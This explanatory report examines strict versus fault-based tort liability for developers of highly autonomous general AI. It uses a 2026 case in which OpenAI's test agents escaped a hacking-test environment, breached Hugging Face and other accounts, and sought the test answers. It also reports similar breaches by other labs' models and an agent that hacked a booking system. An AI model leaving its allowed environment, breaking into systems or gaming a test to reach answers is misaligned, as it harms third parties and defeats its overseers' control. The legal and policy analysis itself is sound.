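# Strict liability for developers of highly autonomous, general AI systems

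## Fault, strict liability and highly autonomous general AI

Proposals for strict liability would make AI developers pay for harm caused by certain advanced AI systems they built, even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Under the default rule in US law, a company pays for an accident only if it was careless. The proposals mainly target systems that act on their own and can perform many kinds of task very well. They belong to tort law, which requires a person who wrongfully harms another to pay damages, even if the two have no contract. A break-in in July 2026 gave the debate a concrete case.

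### The breach of Hugging Face

The intruders were AI agents running at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. An agent is an AI model that can take a series of actions on a computer with little or no human help. The victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's staff were testing the agents' hacking skill in a closed environment and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to the public in a more restricted form, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public statement that the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and tried to get them.

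People at OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but according to the company, nobody told them to leave the test environment or chose Hugging Face as a target. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), describes the breach as happening "with no direct human instruction".

The dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published in late August. Some of OpenAI's agents had already got onto the internet without permission in May, during other work. The events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began on 8 July, when agents taking the hacking test reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's live systems, ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether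 the incident had affected its own data. On 19 July an internal alert prompted OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found that credentials among the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, almost two weeks after the agents reached the internet and eight days after the intrusion ended.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and advises users to replace their access tokens. Reuters reported, in an account carried in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI came forward. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters account contained several inaccuracies but declined to specify them.

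According to OpenAI, the agents also reached four accounts on four other services. They used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI's later report gave details of two outsiders, a user of an unnamed service and a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents took over the Modal customer's application as a launchpad, but did not breach Modal's own platform. Other laboratories have had similar problems. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three companies since April, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test.

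Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has no plans to sue OpenAI over its agents' break-in at his company, but others have gone to court. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to restrict how OpenAI develops its agents (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general sued on 16 November, accusing the company of knowingly testing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). What Hugging Face itself could recover in tort is still hypothetical, but it would depend heavily on the choice of liability rule.

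### What a victim has to prove

If Delangue changed his mind, Hugging Face would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage to succeed in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care.

Duty means that OpenAI owed Hugging Face reasonable care, which may not be easy to establish. People generally owe care to anyone whom their conduct exposes to physical injury or property damage, but US courts are much more reluctant to recognize a duty when the only loss is money. A hacked company's losses are mostly financial, such as staff time, outside investigators and perhaps lost customers.

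Most of the dispute would be over breach, meaning whether OpenAI fell short of that care. Hugging Face could first point to 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research environment. Staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut down that copy of the service, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were on the public internet the next day. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

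OpenAI could answer a negligence claim by pointing out that it had built an isolated environment, that it did act on the second alert, and that the agents got out through a software flaw nobody had known about. It could also repeat that its competitors have had the same trouble, since courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though not as proof. That practice is still taking shape. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) cites unsettled safety norms as one reason negligence is hard to prove against an AI company.

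On these facts, Hugging Face would have a respectable but far from certain argument, largely because OpenAI published a detailed account of its own missteps. If a developer were less forthcoming, the victim would have to obtain the same facts through litigation. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a driverless car runs a red light. A court would have to decide whether an escape from a test environment indicates fault as clearly.

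Causation, the link between the careless act and the loss, looks easier to prove here than it will in many AI cases, because both companies' investigations found the same credentials. OpenAI could still ask the court to reduce the award on the grounds that Hugging Face users had left login details exposed in public and that Hugging Face's own systems had flaws. It could not argue in California that the AI acted on its own, because a 2025 state law rules out that defence, as Lotz noted, though the claimant still has to prove everything else. Finally, the claimant must show damage, an actual loss, which the owners of the two accounts that the agents only read may be unable to do.

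Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it departed from its intended design, its design was unreasonably dangerous, or its warnings were inadequate. For a design claim, many US courts expect the claimant to describe a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted.

Liability for defective commercial products is a poor fit for the July breach. Nobody had bought the research model, which OpenAI was using in-house. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the agents ran it with fewer safeguards than customers' versions had. It is also hard to say what "defective" means for the research model, because OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and it behaved as trained. According to Axios, a new European Union directive will make claims over AI software easier from December 2026, but it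 too concerns defective commercial software.

Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to prove only causation (that OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion) and damage (what the intrusion cost). The court would not need to consider the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, the decision to resume testing, or any evidence about what a careful laboratory would have done. OpenAI would owe the same sum whether its precautions were sloppy or the best in the industry. But the strict rule would first have to cover the case, and lawyers would argue about that instead of about care.

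US courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities ("ultrahazardous" is the older term), and blasting is the standard example. Even when the crew is careful, explosives sometimes throw rock or crack a neighbour's foundations, and the neighbour can do little to prevent it. Few people do blasting, and they profit from it, so courts make them pay for the damage as a cost of doing business.

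The usual test requires that an activity carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that the activity be uncommon. AI as a whole is probably too common by now to meet the second requirement, although running unreleased models through hacking tests might meet it. The physical harm requirement is a further obstacle for a company in Hugging Face's position. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

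Supporters of strict liability therefore look mainly to legislation, including the bills American lawmakers proposed after the breach. Legal scholars disagree about whether the change is wise. Porcaro supports it in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, while the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard, with qualifications.

### Autonomy, generality and capability

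A strict liability rule for all AI would cover even spam filters and chess programs. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposed a narrower target. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from his essay. He identifies three properties. Autonomy is how far a system can act without a person directing or checking it. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can take on, including ones it was not trained for. The third is competence at cognitive tasks, which Aguirre calls intelligence and this report calls capability.

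Each property is familiar on its own. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous, since it works for an hour unsupervised, but it does one simple job. GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, was general because it would attempt almost any question, but its answers were unreliable by an expert's standards, and it did nothing more until it was prompted again. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is capable, since it excels at a problem that defeated scientists for decades, but it works only on that problem.

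In March 2025, Aguirre considered the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence unique to humans. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a fair example of AI that combines them. They worked for days without human direction, ran on general-purpose models, and found software flaws that human specialists had missed. It is harder to say whether they had enough of each property. Aguirre reserves the term "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for systems that match or beat top human experts at roughly all intellectual work, and a successful break-in is evidence of skill in only one area. He also describes his categories as points on a continuous scale, so any law built on them has to set a threshold.

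Aguirre singles out the combination of all three properties for a reason similar to the one for treating blasting as special: some danger may remain after the developer has done everything a careful developer would do. Engineers give an AI system a goal, and the system learns how to reach it without explicit instructions, so nobody can reliably predict what it will do along the way. A narrow system's surprises at least stay within one task, and a person closely supervising a system has a chance to step in. Neither limit applies to a system with all three properties. Aguirre would put strict liability on developers of such systems and offer safe harbours, meaning conditions that relieve a developer of the strict rule, to those who build more limited and controllable ones. He hopes the difference in legal exposure will steer the industry towards these safer designs. His plan combines liability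 with licensing-style regulation and hard caps on computing power.

### Developer, deployer and user

The developer of an AI model is the company that trains it or controls its training and release. A deployer uses someone else's model in a product, service or workflow. The user is the person or business that gives the resulting system its task. The July breach was unusually simple in one respect. OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set the test, so nobody else on its side of the incident was to blame.

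Most cases will involve more parties. Axios described an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. The user presumably did not want it to hack anything. If one company trained the model and another turned it into a booking assistant, each can argue that the other was better placed to prevent the harm. A cloud provider may have hosted the assistant. If the developer released the model for anyone to download and modify, it might not know that the assistant existed.

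Anyone drafting a strict-liability rule for such systems must make five choices. The first is what triggers liability, which could be the kind of system, the size of the harm or something the system did, such as breaking into a computer. The second is whether to hold only the developer liable or deployers and users as well. The third is how to divide damages among several liable parties, including who covers the share of a company that has gone bankrupt. The fourth is which defences to allow, and the most contested is whether a developer that obeyed every applicable regulation should escape liability. The fifth is how to handle harms too large for anyone to pay for. OpenAI could presumably pay for what its agents did to Hugging Face, but an AI system that helped to start a pandemic could cause losses larger than the combined worth of its developer and the developer's insurers.

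## Arguments for and against dropping the fault requirement

The main argument for dropping the fault requirement comes from economics. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) treats the danger from advanced AI as a negative externality, meaning a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders. A developer collects the revenue from a risky system while much of the possible harm falls on other people, so it has too little reason to be careful. The standard economic remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm its system causes.

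Weil, a law professor, would make AI companies pay for harm through the courts after it occurs, rather than tax them in advance for the risk they create. Economists usually recommend a tax for greenhouse gases because they can estimate the damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide fairly well, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks the reverse is true of AI, because outsiders can hardly measure how much risk a given decision at an AI company adds, but once harm occurs they can often trace it to a system and the companies behind it.

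Negligence law already makes developers pay for harm caused by their carelessness, so supporters of strict liability have to explain why careful developers should pay too. They argue that too much risk remains even when developers take care, that the field is too new for courts to judge what counts as care, that the company holds the evidence of carelessness, and that negligence law does little to limit how much of a risky activity a company carries on.

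### Risk that remains after every precaution

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, starts from AI companies' own reports that their models are getting better at exploiting security flaws. Guardrails help, but they are bound to be imperfect because the systems are complex and unpredictable and people can type anything into them. He also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model given an impossible hacking task tried to break into the institute's own infrastructure to find the answers. OpenAI's agents had much the same goal in July.

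Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that following the industry's best practices may not make a model safe to release. If a developer ran all the standard tests and someone then tricked the model into running an internet scam, a negligence claim would probably fail, even if the engineers knew that their guardrails were unlikely to hold. If a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, the responsible choice may be to hold it back until safeguards improve. In *‘Strict liability’*, a November 2026 article, Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology compares AI to explosives and argues that strict liability would shift risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes from AI.

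Almost every activity carries some risk even when people take care, however. Careful drivers kill people, and US law still judges drivers mainly by their care. Supporters need to show that the risk remaining from AI is abnormally large, and Cecil Abungu doubts that they can. Abungu criticized the AI safety community's enthusiasm for strict liability in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Blasting and keeping wild animals had already hurt people when courts singled them out, Abungu argues, and everyone agreed that they were dangerous. AI had not yet caused a catastrophe, and there was no such agreement about the danger of one. Abungu also objects that advocates compare AI to trains, nuclear power and industrial chemicals without explaining which similarities matter, even though none of those technologies operates autonomously.

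That argument predates the Hugging Face breach, which weakens part of it. AI agents have now broken into several companies, so hacking by AI is no longer hypothetical. People still disagree about the chance of a disaster that kills large numbers of people. But such disagreement matters less for liability than for a licensing rule, because a developer pays only if the harm occurs, and one that is sure its system is safe should expect to pay little.

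Abungu also considers it unfair to hold a developer liable if it took every reasonable step. In most countries, a company accused of indirect discrimination (a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group) can defend itself by justifying the practice, and Abungu would give AI developers a similar defense. But if a blameless developer does not pay, the loss falls on an equally blameless victim, who neither built the system nor earned anything from it.

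Strict liability also might not reach every developer, even if a court classed advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that US courts usually refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's control. Courts might therefore hold a developer strictly liable if it runs a model on its own servers but not if it releases the model for download, although a statute could cover both cases.

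### What courts can judge

Negligence law depends on courts being able to recognize a missing precaution. Under a common test, reasonable care includes any precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Porcaro points out that applying this test to AI would force judges and juries to decipher cutting-edge research. Van der Merwe and colleagues share the concern, though they are more cautious about strict liability, which would spare courts this task. In negligence cases, courts can rely on industry standards and expert witnesses, but many leading experts have close professional and social ties to AI companies.

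For example, suppose a deployment would earn a developer $50 million. Even with every precaution that a court could verify, the system has a 1% chance of causing $8 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $80 million. A further precaution, such as a few months of research into a new way of catching deception by the model, would cost $20 million and cut the chance to 0.2%, lowering the expected harm to $16 million. The developer's engineers believe in the research, but no court could later tell whether a reasonable company would have done it.

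| Developer's choice | Expected harm | Developer's gain under negligence | Developer's expected gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy without the research | $80m | $50m | −$30m |
| Do the research, then deploy | $16m | $30m | $14m |
| Do not deploy | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under negligence, the developer owes nothing whether or not it does the research, because it took every precaution that a court can check. It skips the research because doing so earns it $20 million more. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $30 million without the research and gain $14 million with it, so it does the research and deploys. If the developer captures all the system's benefits, the last column also shows the gain or loss to society. All this assumes that the developer could pay $8 billion, which many could not.

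The two rules lead to different outcomes only because the court does not know the costs and benefits of the research. The research costs $20 million and prevents $64 million in expected harm. A court that knew those figures would find it negligent to skip the research, so the developer would do the research under either rule.

Critics think courts can judge developers' care better than this argument suggests. American judges have decided cases that depended on the engineering of a chainsaw and on complex medical and actuarial evidence. Abungu hopes that research by Google DeepMind and others will help define duties for AI developers, and points out that a claimant would only have to prove a breach on the balance of probabilities. Legislatures could also set these duties in statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest duties to test models for misuse and autonomous misbehaviour, install reasonably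 effective safeguards, discuss the risks before major decisions, and protect the most dangerous models from theft.

Such duties would help with precautions that experts already understand, but much less with the research in the example, because a legislature cannot require a technique that nobody has yet shown to work. Weil relies on this point to argue that negligence rewards a developer for adopting established practices, while strict liability also gives it a reason to look for better ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability gives the clearer incentive to exceed existing standards, though they think negligence gives some incentive too.

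However, this argument only works if the developer knows more than the court. If the engineers themselves cannot tell whether the research would cut the risk to 0.2% or leave it at 1%, strict liability will not reliably lead them to the right choice, though it at least gives the company a reason to find out.

Courts would still have to resolve technical disputes under strict liability. The claimant would have to prove that a particular system caused the harm, and someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. But the claimant would no longer have to prove that better development would have prevented the harm, as negligence requires. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that this is hard to prove because even a well-trained system sometimes makes harmful mistakes, so the same harm might have happened anyway.

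Another worry is that judges would bring fault back under a different name. US product liability is often called strict, but courts usually decide design defect claims by asking whether the maker could reasonably have done better. They could read a similar test into a badly drafted AI statute. Courts do hold blasters liable without asking about fault, which shows that they can apply such a rule if its wording leaves no room for a fault test.

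### Evidence inside the company

Justice Roger Traynor, who helped create strict product liability in the mid-20th century, observed that manufacturing processes were often valuable secrets and "beyond the ken of the general public", a remark that Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has revisited. A customer injured by a mass-produced item could not realistically find out what had gone wrong in the factory. A person harmed by an AI agent is in a similar position, because the training records, test results and internal warnings belong to the developer.

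Negligence liability can discourage a company from creating evidence about its model's dangers. An internal memo about those dangers may protect the public if managers act on it, but a claimant can later use it to prove that the company knew of them. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers might therefore investigate less, or write less down. Under strict liability, the memo makes little difference to whether the developer pays, so the company has less reason to avoid commissioning it.

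A legislature could deal with this without abandoning fault. It could require developers to investigate and document risks, and treat the records as evidence of care. It could make developers hand over more documents in litigation. It could also reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer has to show it was careful. Abungu prefers this last approach, which already applies to some claims against airlines. The European Union once proposed something similar for AI. Herbosch thinks shifting the burden would encourage companies to keep detailed logs, and the EU's AI Act requires logging for some systems in any case.

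Reversing the burden of proof would solve much of the evidence problem but not the problem in the $50 million example. That developer could win by proving that it had taken every precaution the court knew how to check. If the court required developers to prove that no better precaution existed, hardly any could, and the rule would in effect be strict liability.

Negligence trials have the advantage of directing attention to the people who made the decisions. According to a Lawfare article defending negligence, strict liability, like rules that focus on a product's technical features, avoids examining the human processes by which companies make AI. Anyone who wants the courts to expose and condemn bad management has reason to keep the fault requirement, at least alongside a strict liability rule.

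Strict liability would also spare victims the cost of proving fault, which could easily exceed a modest loss if it requires expert evidence on how a company trained its model. Under a negligence rule, developers may therefore pay nothing for small and medium-sized harms, even when they are at fault.

### How much of a risky activity goes on

The economist Steven Shavell distinguishes between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A negligence rule addresses the level of care, so a company that meets the standard does not have to pay for any harm it still causes, however often it repeats the activity. Herbosch draws on Shavell's work to explain why negligence can fail to limit excessive activity, while strict liability makes the company pay for every accident it causes and so discourages activity that is not worth its risks.

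Weil illustrates the point with a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. By the same logic, a court hearing a negligence claim over the July breach would examine how OpenAI ran its hacking tests, but probably not whether it should have run so many.

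Unlike the argument about unverifiable precautions, this one holds even if courts know everything about the developer's care. If the deployment in the example earned only $30 million and a court could verify the $20 million of research, a developer under negligence would do the research, deploy and keep $10 million. The remaining $16 million of expected harm would fall on other people, so society would be $6 million worse off than without the deployment. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose that $6 million and would not deploy.

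The usual objection to strict liability is that victims can also prevent accidents, and a company may neglect its own security if the developer always pays. Under a negligence rule, victims bear the losses that careful developers cause, so they have a reason to protect themselves. That incentive is of little use to the many victims of AI who do not know that a system is operating near them. Herbosch gives the examples of a patient whose scan goes to an AI tool and a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car. A company like Hugging Face can do much more to protect itself. The law can preserve its incentive to do so by reducing the award when the victim was careless, which is compatible with strict liability for the developer.

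### Benefits that developers do not capture

Developers usually receive only part of the benefit of their systems, although the example so far has assumed that they receive all of it. Customers may gain far more than they pay, and other people may gain without paying anything. A developer that must still pay for all the harm may abandon systems that society would be better off having. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this risk greater under strict liability than under negligence. Herbosch gives the example of AI that speeds up drug research, where future patients benefit while today's patients suffer from its errors.

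Suppose the original deployment brings other people $100 million on top of the developer's $50 million, and the extra research is not possible. The total benefit is $150 million and the expected harm is $80 million, so society would gain $70 million. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $30 million and does not deploy, so negligence gives the better result here.

The conflict disappears if the research is possible. The developer then expects to gain $14 million under strict liability, so it deploys the safer version, and other people still receive their $100 million. The objection is therefore most serious where developers have no affordable way to make a valuable system safer. Nobody knows how common that is. Weil thinks liability would mostly push developers to adopt safety measures that do not greatly reduce the benefits, and that if this slows them down, the delay is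 often desirable.

For the remaining cases, Weil would pay for the benefits directly, with grants, tax credits and prizes. In the example, a $40 million subsidy would turn the developer's expected loss of $30 million into a gain of $10 million. The developer would still have the full incentive to do the research if it became possible. A negligence rule also acts as a subsidy, since it lets careful developers operate without paying for all the harm they cause, but it is poorly targeted because it helps a trivial app as much as a system for finding new drugs.

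A legislature could instead make developers pay for only part of the harm. With the figures above, a developer that pays for half would do the research when it is possible and deploy without it when it is not. A developer that pays for less than about 31% would skip the research. But the right share depends on numbers that no legislature will have, and any reduction leaves victims with part of the loss. Herbosch sees this difficulty and suggests combining strict liability with compulsory insurance or public subsidies, so that society shares the cost.

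Developers might also raise prices to cover their liability. Weil argues that if faster AI development is worth its risks, customers should be willing to pay enough extra to cover it. Abungu replies that the charges might have to be unusually high to protect a developer from bankruptcy. Both may be right about different systems, since higher prices can cover frequent, moderate losses quite easily, but a small chance of an enormous loss is harder to price. Higher prices also collect nothing from people who benefit without being customers.

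### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues debated Weil in Lawfare in 2024. They disagreed mainly about how much tort law can achieve compared with regulation, and the fault requirement was only part of the dispute.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law to fill the gap until the United States regulates advanced AI, and to support regulation afterwards. A court can judge each case on its facts, while a regulator has to keep rewriting its rules as the technology changes. Lobbyists would find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency. The threat of damages also gives a company another reason to obey safety rules that officials struggle to enforce. But Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

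Tort law misses some kinds of harm. AI that spreads false information during an election may damage a country without injuring anyone in a way a court can compensate. Losses spread thinly over many people rarely justify a lawsuit. The law also develops slowly, since cases can take years and most of them settle before a judge rules on anything. And plaintiffs can't collect more than the company is able to pay.

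Another objection to relying on liability is that it deters a company only to the extent that the company expects to cause harm. The most enthusiastic developers may underestimate the danger most, and they would release the most systems. Regulation can impose the same minimum precautions on every company, whatever it believes about its own models.

Weil answers that legislation can fix the delay. If Congress or a state announces strict liability in advance, he argues, companies will adjust before any case reaches a court, because they respond to the expectation of paying. To address overconfident developers, he proposes compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer's investors put up enough money instead. He admits that this is partly regulation. The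 proposal also depends on insurers being able to judge the risk, and van der Merwe and colleagues question whether they can.

Weil is also less optimistic about regulators. They know less about advanced models than the companies do, yet they must estimate the same risks before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows that a system failed and how. Regulators can enforce established practices, but these may be inadequate because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Weil concludes that liability would hold back innovation less than regulation would for the same reduction in risk.

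Even so, Weil accepts many of these limits. Tort law cannot deal with election interference. It cannot hold a company liable for pushing its rivals to rush out unsafe products by releasing a model for anyone to download. It works badly against developers abroad, and it may not work at all if governments take over AI development. Safety research that helps every developer would still need public money. For disasters too large to pay for, he would have courts award punitive damages in smaller cases.

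The two sides are closer on the fault requirement than it appears from their exchange. Van der Merwe and colleagues recommend studying strict liability for cases where courts would struggle to judge negligence, where evidence of negligence would be hard to produce, or where a negligence rule would discourage companies from looking for risks. Supporters of strict liability give largely the same reasons for it. Weil seems to have the better argument about discovering new precautions, but van der Merwe and colleagues seem to have the better one about overconfidence, which Weil implicitly concedes is a real problem by requiring insurance.

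### Whether existing law is already enough

Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks lawyers exaggerate how much AI disrupts tort law. Unpredictability need not defeat a claim, because a defendant only has to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact accident. Courts already deal with uncertain causation too. When a doctor makes a mistake, it is often unclear whether the patient would have recovered anyway, and some courts award damages for the lost chance of recovery. Herbosch would extend such solutions to AI rather than start again.

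His economic analysis, however, favours strict liability for developers, except where a deployer made an informed choice to rely on the system or where large benefits go to other people. He finds that current US law falls short of this and proposes reinterpreting old rules to move closer to it. A court could treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which liability really is strict. It could also compare an AI system's design with the alternative of not using AI. Deployers would remain liable only for negligence, with a duty of care that grows with what they know. His analysis covers only what he calls weak AI and excludes artificial general intelligence, so it may not apply to the systems at issue here.

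Existing negligence law can cover some accidents like the July breach. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model that writes a computer worm during a test. The worm exploits a flaw in the company's containment measures and spreads around the world. They thought the developer could plausibly be held liable if it had failed to take reasonable precautions. They expected states to differ on this, as states have on whether gun manufacturers must pay for mass shootings.

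The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new AI rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the people behind AI, not the AI itself, are responsible for it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD yönetimi yapay zeka şirketlerine "sorumluluk kalkanı" sağlamayacak*. He added that developers should not expect a federal liability shield. Pringle (2026) quotes him in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* as saying, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility." According to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, his new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents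 immediately and remedy any harm.

Their position has some appeal because it avoids detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months and lets the companies that know most about their systems decide how to make them safe. Weil makes similar points. But refusing to shield developers gives victims no new rights. Existing law still requires proof of fault in most cases, so preferring it largely means preferring a negligence standard.

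Lawyers doubt this is enough. The legal experts in Eastland's report note that there are few precedents on who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told her it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for preventing their models from contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger. By October 2026, Weil was arguing in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* for three changes to the law.

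Others support liability but reject the view that it makes regulation unnecessary. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, calls that view a growing trend on the technolibertarian right. He cites the investor Mark Cuban's reply to Sacks that someone still has to pass new laws for AI or work out how the current ones apply.

Politics, rather than these arguments, could determine whether strict liability is adopted. Before the July breach, Abungu expected it to fail because governments want to win the race for AI and experts disagree about the danger. In September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed making AI companies "liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do", a phrase that leaves no room for a defence of reasonable care.

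## Liability triggered by the kind of system and the size of the harm

Hawley's phrase would cover every AI company and every kind of harm. Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute have drafted narrower rules that apply strict liability to a class of AI systems. The institute's latest bill, the ARCH Act, applies only after a catastrophe.

### Aguirre's rule

An appendix to Aguirre's essay proposes a legal rule based on his three properties. Creating and operating an AI system that is highly autonomous, general and capable would count as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Strict liability would apply by default to any harm the system causes, however small. A developer would face only ordinary fault-based liability if it showed that its system uses little computing power, performs below expert level, handles only a narrow range of tasks, can do very little without a person's involvement,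 or is safe and controllable.

Because the rule covers training and operation as well as sale, it would apply to models that a company uses only in-house, like OpenAI's research model in July. Aguirre would leave the precise definitions to standards written by companies, nonprofits and government agencies, but his proposed safety tiers indicate roughly what he means. A general system is highly capable if it matches human experts across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre thought OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by March 2025. His examples of high autonomy include driverless cars and trading bots. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably count as general, highly capable and highly autonomous, so Hugging Face could claim under this rule even if its losses were small.

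### The ARCH Act

Alex Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill that has no legal force unless a state enacts it. The institute published it under the title *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* on 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach.

The bill applies to developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The draft marks this figure as one that legislators may want to change. The model that does the harm must be able to perform tasks in at least two domains of human thought, such as language, reasoning, analysis or planning, and must be capable of causing a catastrophe.

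Liability also requires a catastrophe, which the bill defines as 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The deaths or injuries can come from a single event or add up over any twelve months, and property damage adds up over twelve months too.

Some of these conditions exclude very little. Almost any chatbot handles both language and reasoning, and a claimant who proves that a model caused a catastrophe has also proved that it was capable of causing one. In practice, coverage depends mainly on the size of the developer's training runs and the amount of harm.

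The ARCH Act does not make autonomy a condition of liability. It mentions autonomy only to rule out the defence that a model acted on its own. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill gives the example of AI that helps develop a bioweapon, where a person acts and the model may only advise. If the model was truly passive, the ARCH Act would still apply, but Aguirre's rule would not.

The ARCH Act, however, would not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI is probably large enough for the bill to apply, but the breach killed nobody and nothing suggests that it caused damage on the required scale. Even a far more expensive hack might not count, because purely financial losses are not obviously property damage. The victims would probably have to show that the hack disrupted critical infrastructure.

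The harm threshold also departs from the law on blasting, which the institute cites as a model and which makes blasters liable even for a single cracked foundation. The ARCH Act declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous but leaves victims of smaller accidents with the claims they already have. A companion bill by Tsalidis (2026), the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would help some of them by treating frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, though those victims would still have to prove a defect.

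### Earlier proposals in Europe

In November 2023, the institute asked the European Union for a much broader rule. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) proposed strict liability for all general-purpose AI, regardless of the system's autonomy or the amount of harm. General-purpose AI meant systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a range of distinct tasks, including some they were not specifically trained for. The threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the ARCH Act's figure, would have covered models already in wide use, such as Meta's Llama 2.

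Fernandez objected to relying on a list of high-risk uses, as EU legislators planned to do, because a general-purpose system can do dangerous things that are not on the list, such as helping to create weapons. She also doubted that expert witnesses could help judges decide what care such a system requires, since even machine learning specialists struggle to explain why a large model produced a particular output. For high-risk systems with a single purpose, she would have kept the fault requirement but made the defendant disprove fault.

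The German law professor Philipp Hacker, by contrast, would limit strict liability for general-purpose models to some of their high-risk uses. In *The European AI Liability Directives*, Hacker (2023) pointed out that one model might run in 1,000 applications, only one of which is high-risk, and that strict liability for all 1,000 could be prohibitively expensive.

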